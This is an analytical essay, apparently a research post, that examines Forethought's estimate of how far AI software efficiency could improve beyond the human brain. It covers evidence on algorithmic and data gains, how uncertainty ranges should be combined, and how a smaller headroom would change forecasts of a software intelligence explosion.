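Suppose a company trains the same design every year, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and increases only the computation. If it measures each year's model against an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger. If it measures against an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2x. Gundlach and colleagues use this example to show that what appear to be regular new discoveries can come from a single old discovery and more computation each year.

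The estimate of zero growth against an ordinary Transformer may be too low. Their 2x gain for mixture-of-experts designs is a rough upper limit drawn from earlier studies. Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7x at 1e22 FLOP and 20x at 1e20 FLOP. The gain rose with computation in both, yet the study at the larger scale found the smaller gain, so the two must differ in more than the size of their runs. If either figure is roughly right, the company would see some growth against an ordinary Transformer, though still much less than against an LSTM.

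Choosing a different level of performance can change an estimate as much as choosing a different baseline. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the computation needed to recognise 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months, more than ten times as fast.

### Two estimates of a decade's progress

Most estimates of past progress don't come from experiments of this kind. *Algorithmic progress in language models* collected the published sizes, datasets and errors of many models, and fitted a formula in which parameters and data become more effective at a steady rate each year. It estimated a 22,000x gain from 2012 to 2023, a doubling every eight months. The method doesn't estimate the gains from particular innovations. It also measures the gains from better algorithms and better data together, so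 it can't show whether they multiply.

The total of 3,360x falls short of the older estimate of 22,000x by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could fill the gap. In OOMs, they have explained about four fifths of the older estimate (own arithmetic), but mostly by extrapolation. Their Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, so training them on 40 tokens per parameter took roughly 6e14 to 2e17 FLOP per run. The compute budget for 2023 is almost five OOMs larger than the largest of these runs (own arithmetic).

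The result is sensitive to the slope of the curves. If the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485x to 35,860x, assuming the curves still agree with the experiments at 1e16 FLOP. Without that assumption, the range is 17x to 2,160,000x. The close match with 22,000x is therefore weaker support than it appears, because the data could also have fit a much lower or higher total.

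The older estimate has a different weakness. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, observes that laboratories choose how much data to use partly based on the quality of their algorithms, which outsiders can't see. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the formula attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data, it overestimates progress.

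Whitfill doesn't know which is more common, but one piece of evidence is that the exponent describing how fast error falls with more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments and about 0.04 in the fit to published models. If the fitted exponent is nine times too small, dividing by it would make yearly progress look nine times too fast. In simulations where true progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

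The ninefold correction is probably too large. Applying it to the whole estimate would leave a gain of only about 3x between 2012 and 2023 (own arithmetic), less than the 7.9x that Gundlach's team measured directly in tiny models. Whitfill calls the correction a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes the low exponent to the range of model sizes in its data.

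Better records might not answer the question soon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation. Its estimates varied widely, and the starting models covered too narrow a range of computation to test whether the gains depend on scale. Epoch AI says relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost an order of magnitude.

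### When better data stops being better

Data is the one area where researchers have run controlled experiments over a fairly wide range of scales. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared training texts while keeping the model design and training settings fixed, in 416 experiments covering a 600-fold range of computation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less computation. Gundlach and colleagues credit the dataset with a 10x gain, but note that most older web datasets are within 3x of one another.

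Neither 6.6x nor 10x is a safe multiplier for data alone, because Llama 3 8B differs from the other model in more than its training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, from over 500 models trained with 1e19 to 1e22 FLOP. Selecting documents that resembled the training questions of standard benchmarks gave a gain of 2.1x over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7x over a pool with only light filtering, so DCLM-Baseline's gain over that pool was about 2.2x (own arithmetic). Models trained on the selected documents did better on the chosen benchmarks but lost some of their broader ability.

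Researchers disagree about whether such gains last at larger scales. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets changed little as models grew. The correlation between results for models with 400 million and 7 billion parameters was 0.84, and it rose to 0.98 when the smaller models had 3 billion. That is hard to reconcile with *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which unfiltered text eventually outperformed filtered text.

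The two experiments supplied text differently. Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally larger pools, always about 57 times as many tokens as the model would read (own arithmetic), so even a strict filter could leave enough fresh text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* kept the pool fixed at 670 million tokens while increasing the computation. DCLM-Baseline's filter left only 2.1% of that pool, or 14 million tokens (own arithmetic), so a large model would soon have read the same text many times. Similarly, in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, keeping the best 10–20% of examples worked best with the least computation, but keeping 40%, the loosest filter in that comparison, worked best with 20 times as much.

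Repetition isn't the whole explanation. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best filter kept the top 3% of text at 1e20 FLOP and the top 30% at 1e23, even when models read nothing twice. Larger models may be better at learning from poor text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, adding documents with their words in random order improved a model with 330 million parameters but made one with 15 million parameters worse.

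Filtering could keep helping until training runs are much larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* projects that an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens would become better to train on than one standard filtered version of it at about 1e30 FLOP. That is 100 times the compute of the training run that Forethought assumes for ASARA, so filtering should still be useful for that run. But the projection is based on pools of at most 10 billion tokens, over four OOMs smaller than the full crawl (own arithmetic).

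These results concern only the lower part of Forethought's 3–300x range for better data, because the experiments didn't include superhuman demonstrations or specially written explanations. Patel and Han didn't test such material either, since most of their collections were selected from the same web crawl.

### From one or two orders of magnitude to ten

The products in these experiments are 0.55 to 1.65 OOMs, while Forethought's seven factors multiply to between 4 and 14 OOMs. One counterexample is enough to show that separate gains don't always multiply, and the joint test of recipes and data is a fairly good one. It is much harder to estimate how large the error would be if the gains were ten OOMs larger.

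The shortfall in that test was 0.47 OOMs, or 29% of the predicted total. If the shortfall is a fixed amount for each overlapping pair, one such pair would reduce the 14 OOMs at the top of Forethought's list to 13.5 and the 4 OOMs at the bottom to 3.5. If it is a fixed share of the total, they would fall to 10 and 2.9 (own arithmetic). An experiment at one scale, with one old and one new endpoint, can't show which rule is right. The calculation for an undertrained learner supports a proportional rule for that particular overlap, because the exaggeration grew with the claimed improvement in data. No comparable calculation exists for better algorithms or for freedom from biological constraints.

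The choice of factors limits these experiments as seriously as the range does. Recipes and datasets for language models correspond loosely to two of the seven advantages, better algorithms and better data. Every model already used backpropagation and shared weights. None was as undertrained as a brain appears to be, and none learned from superhuman demonstrations.

A more informative experiment would vary several factors together and repeat the comparison at several scales. Seven factors, each present or absent, give 128 combinations. Training all of them at five budgets would take 640 runs (own arithmetic), not many more than the 500 or so models used in the study of benchmark-matched data. To study some of the advantages, researchers could handicap small networks by undertraining them, restricting them to local learning rules or feeding them irrelevant text, and then remove the handicaps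 one at a time and together. The results would show which handicaps overlap and whether the overlap grows with the size of the gains, but they would provide little evidence about superhuman demonstrations.

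## How should the uncertainty ranges be combined?

Even if the seven advantages over the brain didn't overlap at all, 4–14 OOMs would be a misleading range for their total, because the seven true values are very unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges.

### Why the guesses add as logarithms

The guess that better data is worth 3–300x is better represented by a log-uniform distribution than by a uniform one. Someone who guesses "3 to 300" usually means that the gain is as likely to be 3–30x as 30–300x. A log-uniform distribution gives those two ranges equal probability, which puts the median at 30x. A uniform distribution would instead give a 91% chance of a gain above 30x (own arithmetic).

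Multiplying gains means adding their OOMs, so the centre of the total is the sum of the factors' centres, and the standard formula for sums gives the spread. Forethought's simulation also uses OOMs.

### Overlap moves the centre, dependence changes the width

Two gains overlap if they remove the same inefficiency in the learner. For example, two tools that delete the same useless text overlap completely, even if we know that each is worth exactly 10x on its own. Dependence between the uncertainties is a separate matter of what the forecaster knows. The uncertainties are dependent if finding out that one gain is large would make the forecaster expect the other to be large too, which can happen even when the gains don't overlap.

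Suppose two gains are each between 1 and 3 OOMs. The table shows their total with and without a fixed overlap of 1 OOM, and with uncertainties that are either independent or perfectly correlated (own arithmetic).

| Overlap | Uncertainties | Centre, in OOMs | 90% range, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Independent | 4 | 2.6–5.4 |
| None | Always high or low together | 4 | 2.2–5.8 |
| 1 OOM | Independent | 3 | 1.6–4.4 |
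| 1 OOM | Always high or low together | 3 | 1.2–4.8 |

In practice the effects are harder to separate. If the overlap grows in proportion to the gains, it both lowers and narrows the range. Any uncertainty about the size of the overlap widens the range somewhat.

### Adding the low ends and the high ends

The totals 4 and 14 are the outer bounds of what the seven ranges allow. They would be the 5th and 95th percentiles of the total only if the ends of each range were that factor's 5th and 95th percentiles and all seven factors were always high or low together. If the factors vary independently, extreme totals are rare, as they are with dice. Seven dice can total anything from 7 to 42, but about nine rolls in ten come out between 17 and 32. Seven ones come up once in 280,000 rolls (own arithmetic).

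Risk analysts have argued about this for decades. *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992), a paper from the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection, lists "compounding conservativeness" among the common criticisms of its methods. Critics say assessors choose a protective value for each input and then multiply them all.

Burmaster and Harris (1993) made the same criticism of the US Environmental Protection Agency in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*. Superfund is the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The agency had decided that, after a clean-up, no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris argued that its guidance combined so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups would protect people far more than this limit required.

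If an assessor multiplies four independent inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, the true product will exceed the estimate about once in 2,000 cases rather than once in 20 (own arithmetic). This assumes the inputs are equally uncertain on a log scale and roughly bell-shaped.

A regulator who makes a cautious assumption at every step overestimates the risk, because the errors all go in the same direction. Adding all the low ends together and all the high ends together compounds errors in both directions, so the range is too wide, although its centre stays where it should be.

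### Seven independent ranges

If T is the total gain in OOMs, its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is

Var(T) = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of factor i in OOMs, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between factors i and j, and the second sum counts each pair once. A log-uniform factor whose range is w OOMs wide has a standard deviation of w/√12. For undertraining, the range of 1–5 OOMs gives 4/√12 = 1.15. For better data, 0.5–2.5 OOMs gives 0.58.

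If the factors are independent, every correlation is zero and only the first sum remains. The variance is then 2.0, so the standard deviation is 1.4 OOMs. The centre is 8.9 OOMs, and the 90% range is about 6.6–11.2 OOMs (own arithmetic), or a multiplier of roughly 4 million to 170 billion. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together gives a wider range of 7,000 to 90 trillion.

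This result doesn't depend much on what the ends of each range mean. Forethought doesn't state whether 3–300x is an outer bound or whether the true value could fall outside it. If each range is instead the middle 90% of a bell curve on the log scale, the total has a 90% range of 6.5–11.4 OOMs. The chance of a total above 14 OOMs is then about 1 in 2,700 (own arithmetic).

Because the formula squares the widths, the widest range matters most. Undertraining accounts for two thirds of the variance, better data for 17% and freedom from physical constraints for 10%. The three factors with ranges of 3–10x together contribute about 3%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's paper argued that an estimate is only as accurate as its least accurate input, which is nearly true here. If we knew that undertraining was worth exactly 3 OOMs, the 90% range would shrink to about 7.5–10.3. Knowing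 the exact values of all three 3–10x factors instead would hardly narrow the original range (own arithmetic).

### Why the uncertainties are probably linked

There are several reasons to expect the seven factors to be high or low together rather than to vary independently. The main one is that nobody knows how close evolution came to the best possible learner. Escaping physical constraints, combining the best human variants and redesigning the learning algorithm would all gain little if evolution came very close, but could all gain a lot if it left much room for improvement.

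Undertraining may belong in the same group. If the brain learns a thousand times as much from each experience as a language model does, the gain from fixing undertraining falls by more than 2 OOMs, as calculated earlier. A brain that good at learning would also be harder to improve in other ways.

The guesses may also share errors because they come from the same people. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) note in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that answers to the Drake equation seem to depend heavily on whether the person choosing the numbers is an optimist or a pessimist. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors. An optimist about AI could likewise guess high on every factor. If Davidson published each interviewee's guesses, anyone could check whether those who guessed high on one factor also guessed high on the rest.

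The table shows how different links would change the range. The centre is 8.9 OOMs in every row (own arithmetic).

| Assumption | Standard deviation, in OOMs | 90% range, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven independent | 1.4 | 6.6–11.2 |
| Constraints, variation and algorithms move together | 1.6 | 6.3–11.5 |
| The same three and undertraining move together | 2.1 | 5.6–12.2 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 2.3 | about 5–13 |
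| All seven move together | 2.9 | 4.4–13.4 |

Linking the three algorithm factors makes little difference because their ranges are fairly narrow. It matters much more whether undertraining moves with the others.

Some links between the estimates could instead make the total more certain. Suppose a forecaster knows roughly how large the combined gain from freedom from physical constraints and better algorithms is, but not how much of backpropagation's contribution to count under each. A high estimate for one then implies a low estimate for the other, and the errors partly cancel.

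If we knew nothing about how the seven factors are linked, the 95th percentile of the total could be anywhere from 8.7 to 13.7 OOMs, even with the range for each factor fixed. The uncertainties could even cancel exactly, making the total certain to be 8.9 OOMs (own arithmetic), though that is very unlikely. The width of the total's range therefore depends heavily on the links between factors, which the seven ranges don't include.

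How much the links between factors matter varies from case to case. Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors of the Drake equation as uncorrelated in their main calculation, but they acknowledge that strong enough correlations could affect conclusions like theirs. For example, life could spread between planets, or a burst of gamma rays could affect many planets at once. They tested these two cases and found a modest effect. Nobody has done a similar test for the advantages over the brain.

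### The cut from 14 to 10

Forethought lowered the top of its range from 14 to 10 OOMs because 14 seemed extremely high and because some gains might have been counted twice. Only the second reason is about overlap. The first is largely a problem of how the ranges were combined, because even if no gains overlapped, a total of 14 would be very unlikely unless the uncertainties were strongly linked.

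If the factors are independent, the 95th percentile of the combined gain is 11.2 OOMs, not 14. Forethought lowers the top of its range from 14 to 10, so correcting the aggregation accounts for 2.8 of the 4 OOMs removed and leaves only 1.2 for overlap. The same correction should raise the bottom of the range from 4 to 6.6, but Forethought leaves it at 4. The midpoint therefore falls from 9 to 7, and correcting the aggregation doesn't justify any of this hundredfold reduction in the central estimate.

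The estimate therefore depends heavily on the reason for the cut. If the whole cut is for aggregation, the centre should stay at 8.9 OOMs, with a 72% chance that the total is above 8. If the whole cut is for overlap, and overlap removes the same share of every total, each total should shrink by about 28%. The centre is then 6.4, the 90% range is 4.7–8.0, and the chance of more than 8 OOMs is only about 5% (own arithmetic).

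The history of the 10-OOM upper limit suggests that it is a judgement about what is plausible rather than a calculation of either effect. The LessWrong version originally gave the full range as 4–12 OOMs. A reader added up the high ends, got 14 and pointed out the mistake. Davidson agreed and said he would correct the sum, but he kept 10 as the top of the range in the main results. The reduction from the sum therefore grew from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new evidence of overlap.

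The same reader also disagreed that the high end was "so extremely high", because the estimate concerns the limits of arbitrarily powerful technology and there is little to compare it with. Davidson described his estimate of 6 OOMs of room for energy efficiency as only about 2x less than 14 "in log space", but the difference is 8 OOMs, or a factor of 100 million.

These comments concern whether software could ever improve by 14 OOMs. The aggregation argument only shows that 14 is an unlikely total for the ranges on the list, and those ranges may be too narrow. If the gain from better algorithms could be anywhere from 3x to the 3 million x that another reader suggested, the centre of the total would rise from 8.9 to 11.4 OOMs and its 90% range would be about 8–15, even if the factors are independent (own arithmetic). Anyone who agrees with that reader would do better to widen the individual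 ranges than to multiply all the extremes, which treats a well-supported factor the same as a wild guess.

A more consistent method is to combine the ranges first and then subtract for overlap. As the comparison of the advantages showed, complete overlap within two groups would lower the middle of the range by about 3.2 OOMs. If the true reduction is equally likely to be anything from zero to 3.2, the middle falls to 7.3 and the 90% range becomes about 4.5–10.1 (own arithmetic). This treats the overlap as independent of the size of the gains, which is probably not quite right, but the result is close to Forethought's 4–10. Forethought's range is reasonable mostly because leaving the bottom at 4 happens to allow for about the right amount of overlap there.

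People's estimates of a total may depend on whether they estimate it directly or build it from parts. Forethought cites a survey that asked five researchers how much ASARA would speed up AI progress. The geometric mean of their answers (the average on a log scale) was 5x when they estimated the total directly and 14x when they estimated the separate sources of the speedup. This doesn't prove that itemised estimates are too high, since the survey covered only five people and there is no way to know which answer is closer to the truth. But it would be easy to ask people who estimate the seven advantages for a direct estimate of the total as well, and a large difference would be a warning sign.

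### Adding the gap between ASARA and the brain

Forethought again adds the ends of its ranges when it combines the two steps of the estimate, 2–6 OOMs from ASARA to the brain and 4–10 OOMs from the brain to effective limits. This gives a total of 6–16 OOMs, and the simulation treats every value in that range as equally likely. That distribution would follow if each step were uniformly distributed and the two were perfectly correlated, so that a large first gap always came with a large second gap.

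If the steps are independent, middle totals are more likely than extreme ones because more combinations produce them. A total of 11 could be 2 + 9, 4 + 7 or 6 + 5, but 16 requires both steps at their maximum. The total's 5th and 95th percentiles are about 7.5 and 14.5, and the chance of more than 14 OOMs is 8% instead of 20%. The table compares these results with two others that replace the 4–10 range with the independent sum of the seven factors (own arithmetic).

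| Method | Centre, in OOMs | 90% range, in OOMs | Chance of more than 14 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 6 to 16 equally likely | 11 | 6.5–15.5 | 20% |
| 2–6 and 4–10, independent | 11 | 7.5–14.5 | 8% |
| 2–6 and the seven factors, independent, no overlap | 12.9 | 9.9–15.9 | 28% |
| The same, less 0–3.2 OOMs for overlap | 11.3 | 7.9–14.7 | 10% |

If overlap is ignored, better aggregation makes very large totals more likely than they are in the simulation, because it restores the high values that the simulation cuts off. A forecaster who corrects only the aggregation would therefore become more confident that the headroom is large.

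The two steps may even be negatively correlated. The 2–6 range partly reflects uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs. If the brain uses ten times less than Forethought assumes, it is a more efficient learner, and ASARA is 5 OOMs behind it instead of 4. But the estimated gain from fixing the brain's undertraining also falls by 1 OOM, from 4.7 to 3.7 in the earlier calculation. The two changes cancel in the total because the brain is only an intermediate point between ASARA and the limits. If the correlation between the steps were −0.5, the 90% range would narrow to about 8.5–13.5 (own arithmetic).

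A forecaster might still keep the flat 6–16 range as a rough allowance for unlisted advantages and overconfident guesses. That would be reasonable, given how little evidence there is for most of the factors, but it would be clearer to state the allowance separately so that readers could judge whether it is large enough.

### Why the mean is much larger than the median

If a gain is log-uniform between 3x and 300x, its median is 30x but its mean is about 64x, because values near 300x raise the mean far more than values near 3x lower it.

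Multiplying several uncertain gains widens the gap between the mean and the median. With seven independent factors, the median multiplier is about 800 million, while the mean is more than 50 times larger, at about 45 billion. The true multiplier has only about a 12% chance of being as large as the mean. If all seven factors move together, the median stays the same but the mean rises to almost 4 trillion (own arithmetic). The mean therefore depends heavily on how strongly the factors are linked, which nobody has measured.

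Sandberg and colleagues show how misleading the mean can be. In their toy example, the chance that a star has intelligent life is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting each factor to its average of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, or an expected 100 stars with intelligent life in a galaxy of 100 billion. On that estimate, the probability of an empty galaxy is only 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. With random draws, the mean is still 100 stars with intelligent life, but the median is only about 9 (own arithmetic).

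The gap between the mean and the median is larger still in their version of the real Drake equation, where the mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. Uncertainty about the rate at which life begins, which they treat as spanning many tens of OOMs, accounts for a little under half of that gap in OOMs, and the wide ranges of the other factors account for the rest (own arithmetic).

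Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together exaggerates the uncertainty in the estimate of headroom. Giving each factor a distribution and calculating the distribution of the product avoids this. The same method fixes the Drake equation, where using single best guesses hides the uncertainty.

The median is a better summary of the headroom than the mean because Forethought converts each OOM into a year of AI progress. The mean multiplier of 45 billion is about 10.7 OOMs, compared with 8.9 for the median. A forecaster who multiplied the average gains and then took the logarithm would therefore add nearly two years of progress to the estimate (own arithmetic).

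## How much would a smaller total change forecasts of AI progress?

The two main results of Forethought's simulation are the chance that software alone delivers at least three years of AI progress within one year and the chance that it delivers at least ten. Losing a few orders of magnitude of headroom would change the three-year result only a little, but it could halve the ten-year result.

### How the simulation uses headroom

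The simulation doubles software again and again and calculates how long each doubling takes. The main input is r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Automated researchers run on the software they improve, so better software also means more research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of software comes faster than the last:

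next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The parameter p describes how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Forethought's median for p is 0.3, which means twice as many researchers make progress about 23% faster. With r at its median of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, and with r = 2, it takes about 10% less (own arithmetic).

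If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Forethought prevents this by subtracting a constant amount from r after each doubling, chosen so that r reaches zero at the effective limits. If r starts at r₀, its value after software has covered a fraction x of the distance is r₀(1 − x). Acceleration stops when this equals 1, so

x = 1 − 1/r₀

For r₀ = 1.2, acceleration ends one sixth of the way through the headroom. With headroom of 6, 11 or 16 OOMs, that is after 1.0, 1.8 or 2.7 OOMs. For r₀ = 2.4, it ends after 3.5, 6.4 or 9.3 OOMs (own arithmetic). Software keeps improving after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

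The next table shows how many years of AI progress the rule implies for the first year after ASARA arrives, if ASARA initially makes software progress 8 times faster (Forethought's median). Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all AI progress, so software alone would need eight doublings to produce a year's worth of overall progress. The last column shows what would happen if r stayed at 1.2 until software hit the limit (own arithmetic, to the nearest year).

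| Headroom, in OOMs | r falls steadily from 1.2 | r falls steadily from 2.4 | r stays at 1.2 until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 11 | 4 years | 10 years | 11 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 15 years | 16 years |

At the median r, research slows down long before software reaches its limits, so 10 extra orders of magnitude (OOMs) of headroom add only about two years of progress. At the higher r, software nearly reaches its limits within the year, and each OOM of headroom adds almost a full year of progress.

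The forecast depends heavily on how r falls, as the last column shows. With 11 OOMs of headroom, replacing the steady decline with a sudden stop raises progress in the first year from 4 years' worth to 11, a much bigger change than any in the first column. Forethought acknowledges that the steady decline is a very specific assumption and could be too aggressive or too conservative.

Headroom has an even larger effect on top speed. With r starting at 2.4, software at its fastest doubles about every 30 hours with 6 OOMs of headroom, every 5 hours with 11, and every hour with 16 (own arithmetic). In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought considers it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, and doesn't rule out faster progress. Doubling effective compute daily would mean about two doublings of software a day. Capping the growth of effective compute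 at one doubling a day would hardly affect the one-year results, because it would still grow by 10 OOMs in about five weeks.

### Headroom also affects r

Forethought's median r of 1.2 itself depends on an estimate of headroom. The calculation starts from 1.4, which Epoch AI derived from progress in image recognition. Forethought raises this to 4 because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers and because developers keep improving models after the main training run. It then lowers r to 1.7 because the stock of chips is fixed, so researchers can't run more experiments each year or look for improvements that work only in larger training runs.

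The last step, from 1.7 to 1.2, allows for progress before ASARA arrives. Forethought assumes that software is about 10 OOMs from its limits and will improve by about 3 OOMs by 2030. If r falls in proportion to the remaining distance, it drops to 1.7 × 7/10, or about 1.2. The table repeats this calculation for other distances. The last column scales Forethought's range for r, 0.4–3.6, in proportion to the median (own arithmetic).

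| Distance from current software to the limits, in OOMs | Distance left when ASARA arrives | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.97 | 49% |
| 10 | 7 | 1.2 | 58% |
| 14 | 11 | 1.3 | 63% |

With a distance of 7 OOMs, the median r is just below the threshold, so progress would slow down from the start. But the chance of acceleration changes much less than this suggests, because the range for r is so wide. According to a summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, claims about a software intelligence explosion rest on weak data and misspecified models. A 0.2 adjustment to the median r is small compared with that uncertainty.

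The table also shows that Forethought's r is inconsistent with its headroom, so either r is slightly too low or the headroom is too large. If software is 10 OOMs from its limits today, only 7 will be left when ASARA arrives, but the simulation's midpoint is 11. For 11 to be left, software would need to be 14 OOMs from its limits today, which gives a median r of 1.3.

The simulation draws r and headroom independently, so changing only the headroom understates the effect of a smaller total. If headroom falls from 11 OOMs to 8 and r stays at 1.2, the accelerating phase shrinks from 1.8 OOMs to 1.3. If r also depends on headroom, as in the table, the phase shrinks from 2.8 OOMs to 1.5, and it disappears when less than about 4.3 OOMs are left when ASARA arrives (own arithmetic).

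### Which results depend on a large headroom?

Forethought reports these probabilities from its main simulation:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The 57% comes mostly from the initial speed-up, so a forecaster could get almost the same answer without assuming any further acceleration. If software progress became 6 times faster when ASARA arrived and stayed at that pace, one year would bring six years of software progress, equivalent to three years of overall progress. Forethought's range for the speed-up is log-uniform from 2x to 32x, which gives a 60% chance of at least 6x.

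The four-month results depend much more on acceleration. At a constant pace, three years of progress in four months would take an 18x speed-up, which has only a 21% chance. Ten years in four months would take 60x, which is outside the range (own arithmetic). The published 12% must therefore come entirely from simulations with accelerating progress and at least 10 OOMs of headroom.

Ten years of progress within one year also requires at least 10 OOMs, and 60% of the simulation's range of 6–16 meets that condition. If the range were 3 OOMs lower, at 3–13, only 30% of it would. The 18% would then fall to about 9%, even if everything else were equally favourable (own arithmetic). It would probably fall further, because r would also be lower and fewer simulations would be well above 10 OOMs.

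Overlap alone doesn't justify a cut that large, since the corrected total given earlier is centred on 11.3 OOMs, close to the simulation's 11. But the calculation shows how much the ten-year result depends on the upper part of the range.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of Forethought's paper, Davidson tried an upper limit of 16 OOMs beyond the brain, which raised the top of the total to 22 OOMs. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in under four months rose from roughly zero to roughly 10%.

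Forethought also ran a variant in which AI starts to speed up research before ASARA arrives. This simulation begins with less advanced software, so it has 9–19 OOMs of headroom, and the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. The extra headroom explains only part of this increase, because Forethought also raised r. The share of the headroom range with at least 10 OOMs grows from 60% to 90%, and a proportional increase would raise the chance from 18% to 27% (own arithmetic). Davidson thought the new inputs had a bigger effect than the gradual start, which on its own makes the explosion slower.

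For any plausible total, the seven advantages provide too little headroom for thirty years of progress in one year. Forethought says that pace would take about 30 OOMs of headroom or a radically new kind of AI. Multiplying all seven advantages, with no allowance for overlap, gives at most 20 OOMs above ASARA.

Even a small headroom would allow very large changes. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that 6 OOMs of effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 4 times faster and much more capable. On that estimate, a laboratory that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts would end with 30 million superintelligent ones. The bottom of Forethought's range is enough for 6 OOMs, though at the median r the simulation gets only about halfway there in the first year.

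### Comparing the total with past progress

Forethought compares its range with the largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI had measured, 2 OOMs in three years. Three years' worth of AI progress from software alone would require 3 OOMs, which is not far beyond that gain. Ten years' worth would require 10 OOMs, which is 100 million times the measured gain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a larger gain over a longer period: 22,000x over 11 years, or 4.3 OOMs (own arithmetic). Davidson argues that 10 OOMs is more than many fields of technology have ever achieved and comparable to the gains in computing hardware. He thinks there is a good chance that r falls below 1 before software has improved that much, even if it starts above 1.

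These records mostly measure savings at a fixed level of performance, while the headroom refers to extra capability from fixed computation. In the comments on Forethought's paper, Davidson suggested a way to measure that extra capability. Researchers could train the best model possible today with the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, then extend the old scaling curves to estimate how much computation the methods of 2019 would have needed to match it. He knew of no data from such a test. The result would depend on extrapolating the old curves, but it would be a better comparison for the 4–10 OOMs beyond the brain.

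Other kinds of software have improved at very uneven rates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a study of many families of algorithms over several decades. On large problems, close to half of the families hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year. They also cite OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.6 OOMs. The variation between families of algorithms is a reason to doubt that any single historical rate can show how much more AI software can improve.

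### What other forecasters assume about limits

Eth and Davidson say it is very difficult to tell how far away the limits are, but they see no good reason to expect them to be only slightly above ASARA. Humans were presumably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. ASARA will also probably need orders of magnitude more training computation than a human brain, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. These arguments support a large headroom, but they are not independent evidence for Forethought's estimate, which also starts by comparing training computation.

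According to Forethought's summary of their 2025 essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress, whereas Forethought expects at least several. An explosion could be that short even with a lot of headroom. In Forethought's simulation, acceleration ends after one OOM if r is 1.2 and headroom is 6 OOMs, and also if r is 1.1 and headroom is 11 (own arithmetic). At Forethought's medians, acceleration lasts for only 1.8 OOMs, and the remaining OOMs come while progress is still fast but slowing down. The two forecasts may therefore differ less about acceleration than they appear to.

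A lack of computation can have the same effect as a low ceiling, as in the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That limit would depend on how many chips the laboratory had when the explosion began, so a list of advantages over the brain wouldn't show it.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, relied less on estimates of r. For its research supplement, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up the work. Their median forecast has eight months between an AI that matches the best human programmers and a superintelligent AI researcher. Forethought treats the first as roughly equivalent to ASARA, and converts the eight months to about six years of progress at the recent pace. The scenario reaches superintelligence in every cognitive field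 five months later, which Forethought treats as perhaps four more years of progress.

That makes 10 OOMs in 13 months, and Forethought's simulation gives about a 20% chance of faster progress. If software could supply only 8 OOMs, the last 2 would have to come from more chips, or the scenario would have to reach superintelligence with less effective compute than Forethought's conversion implies. That conversion is very rough because it relies on Greenblatt's guess about how much effective compute it takes to move up the ranks of human experts.

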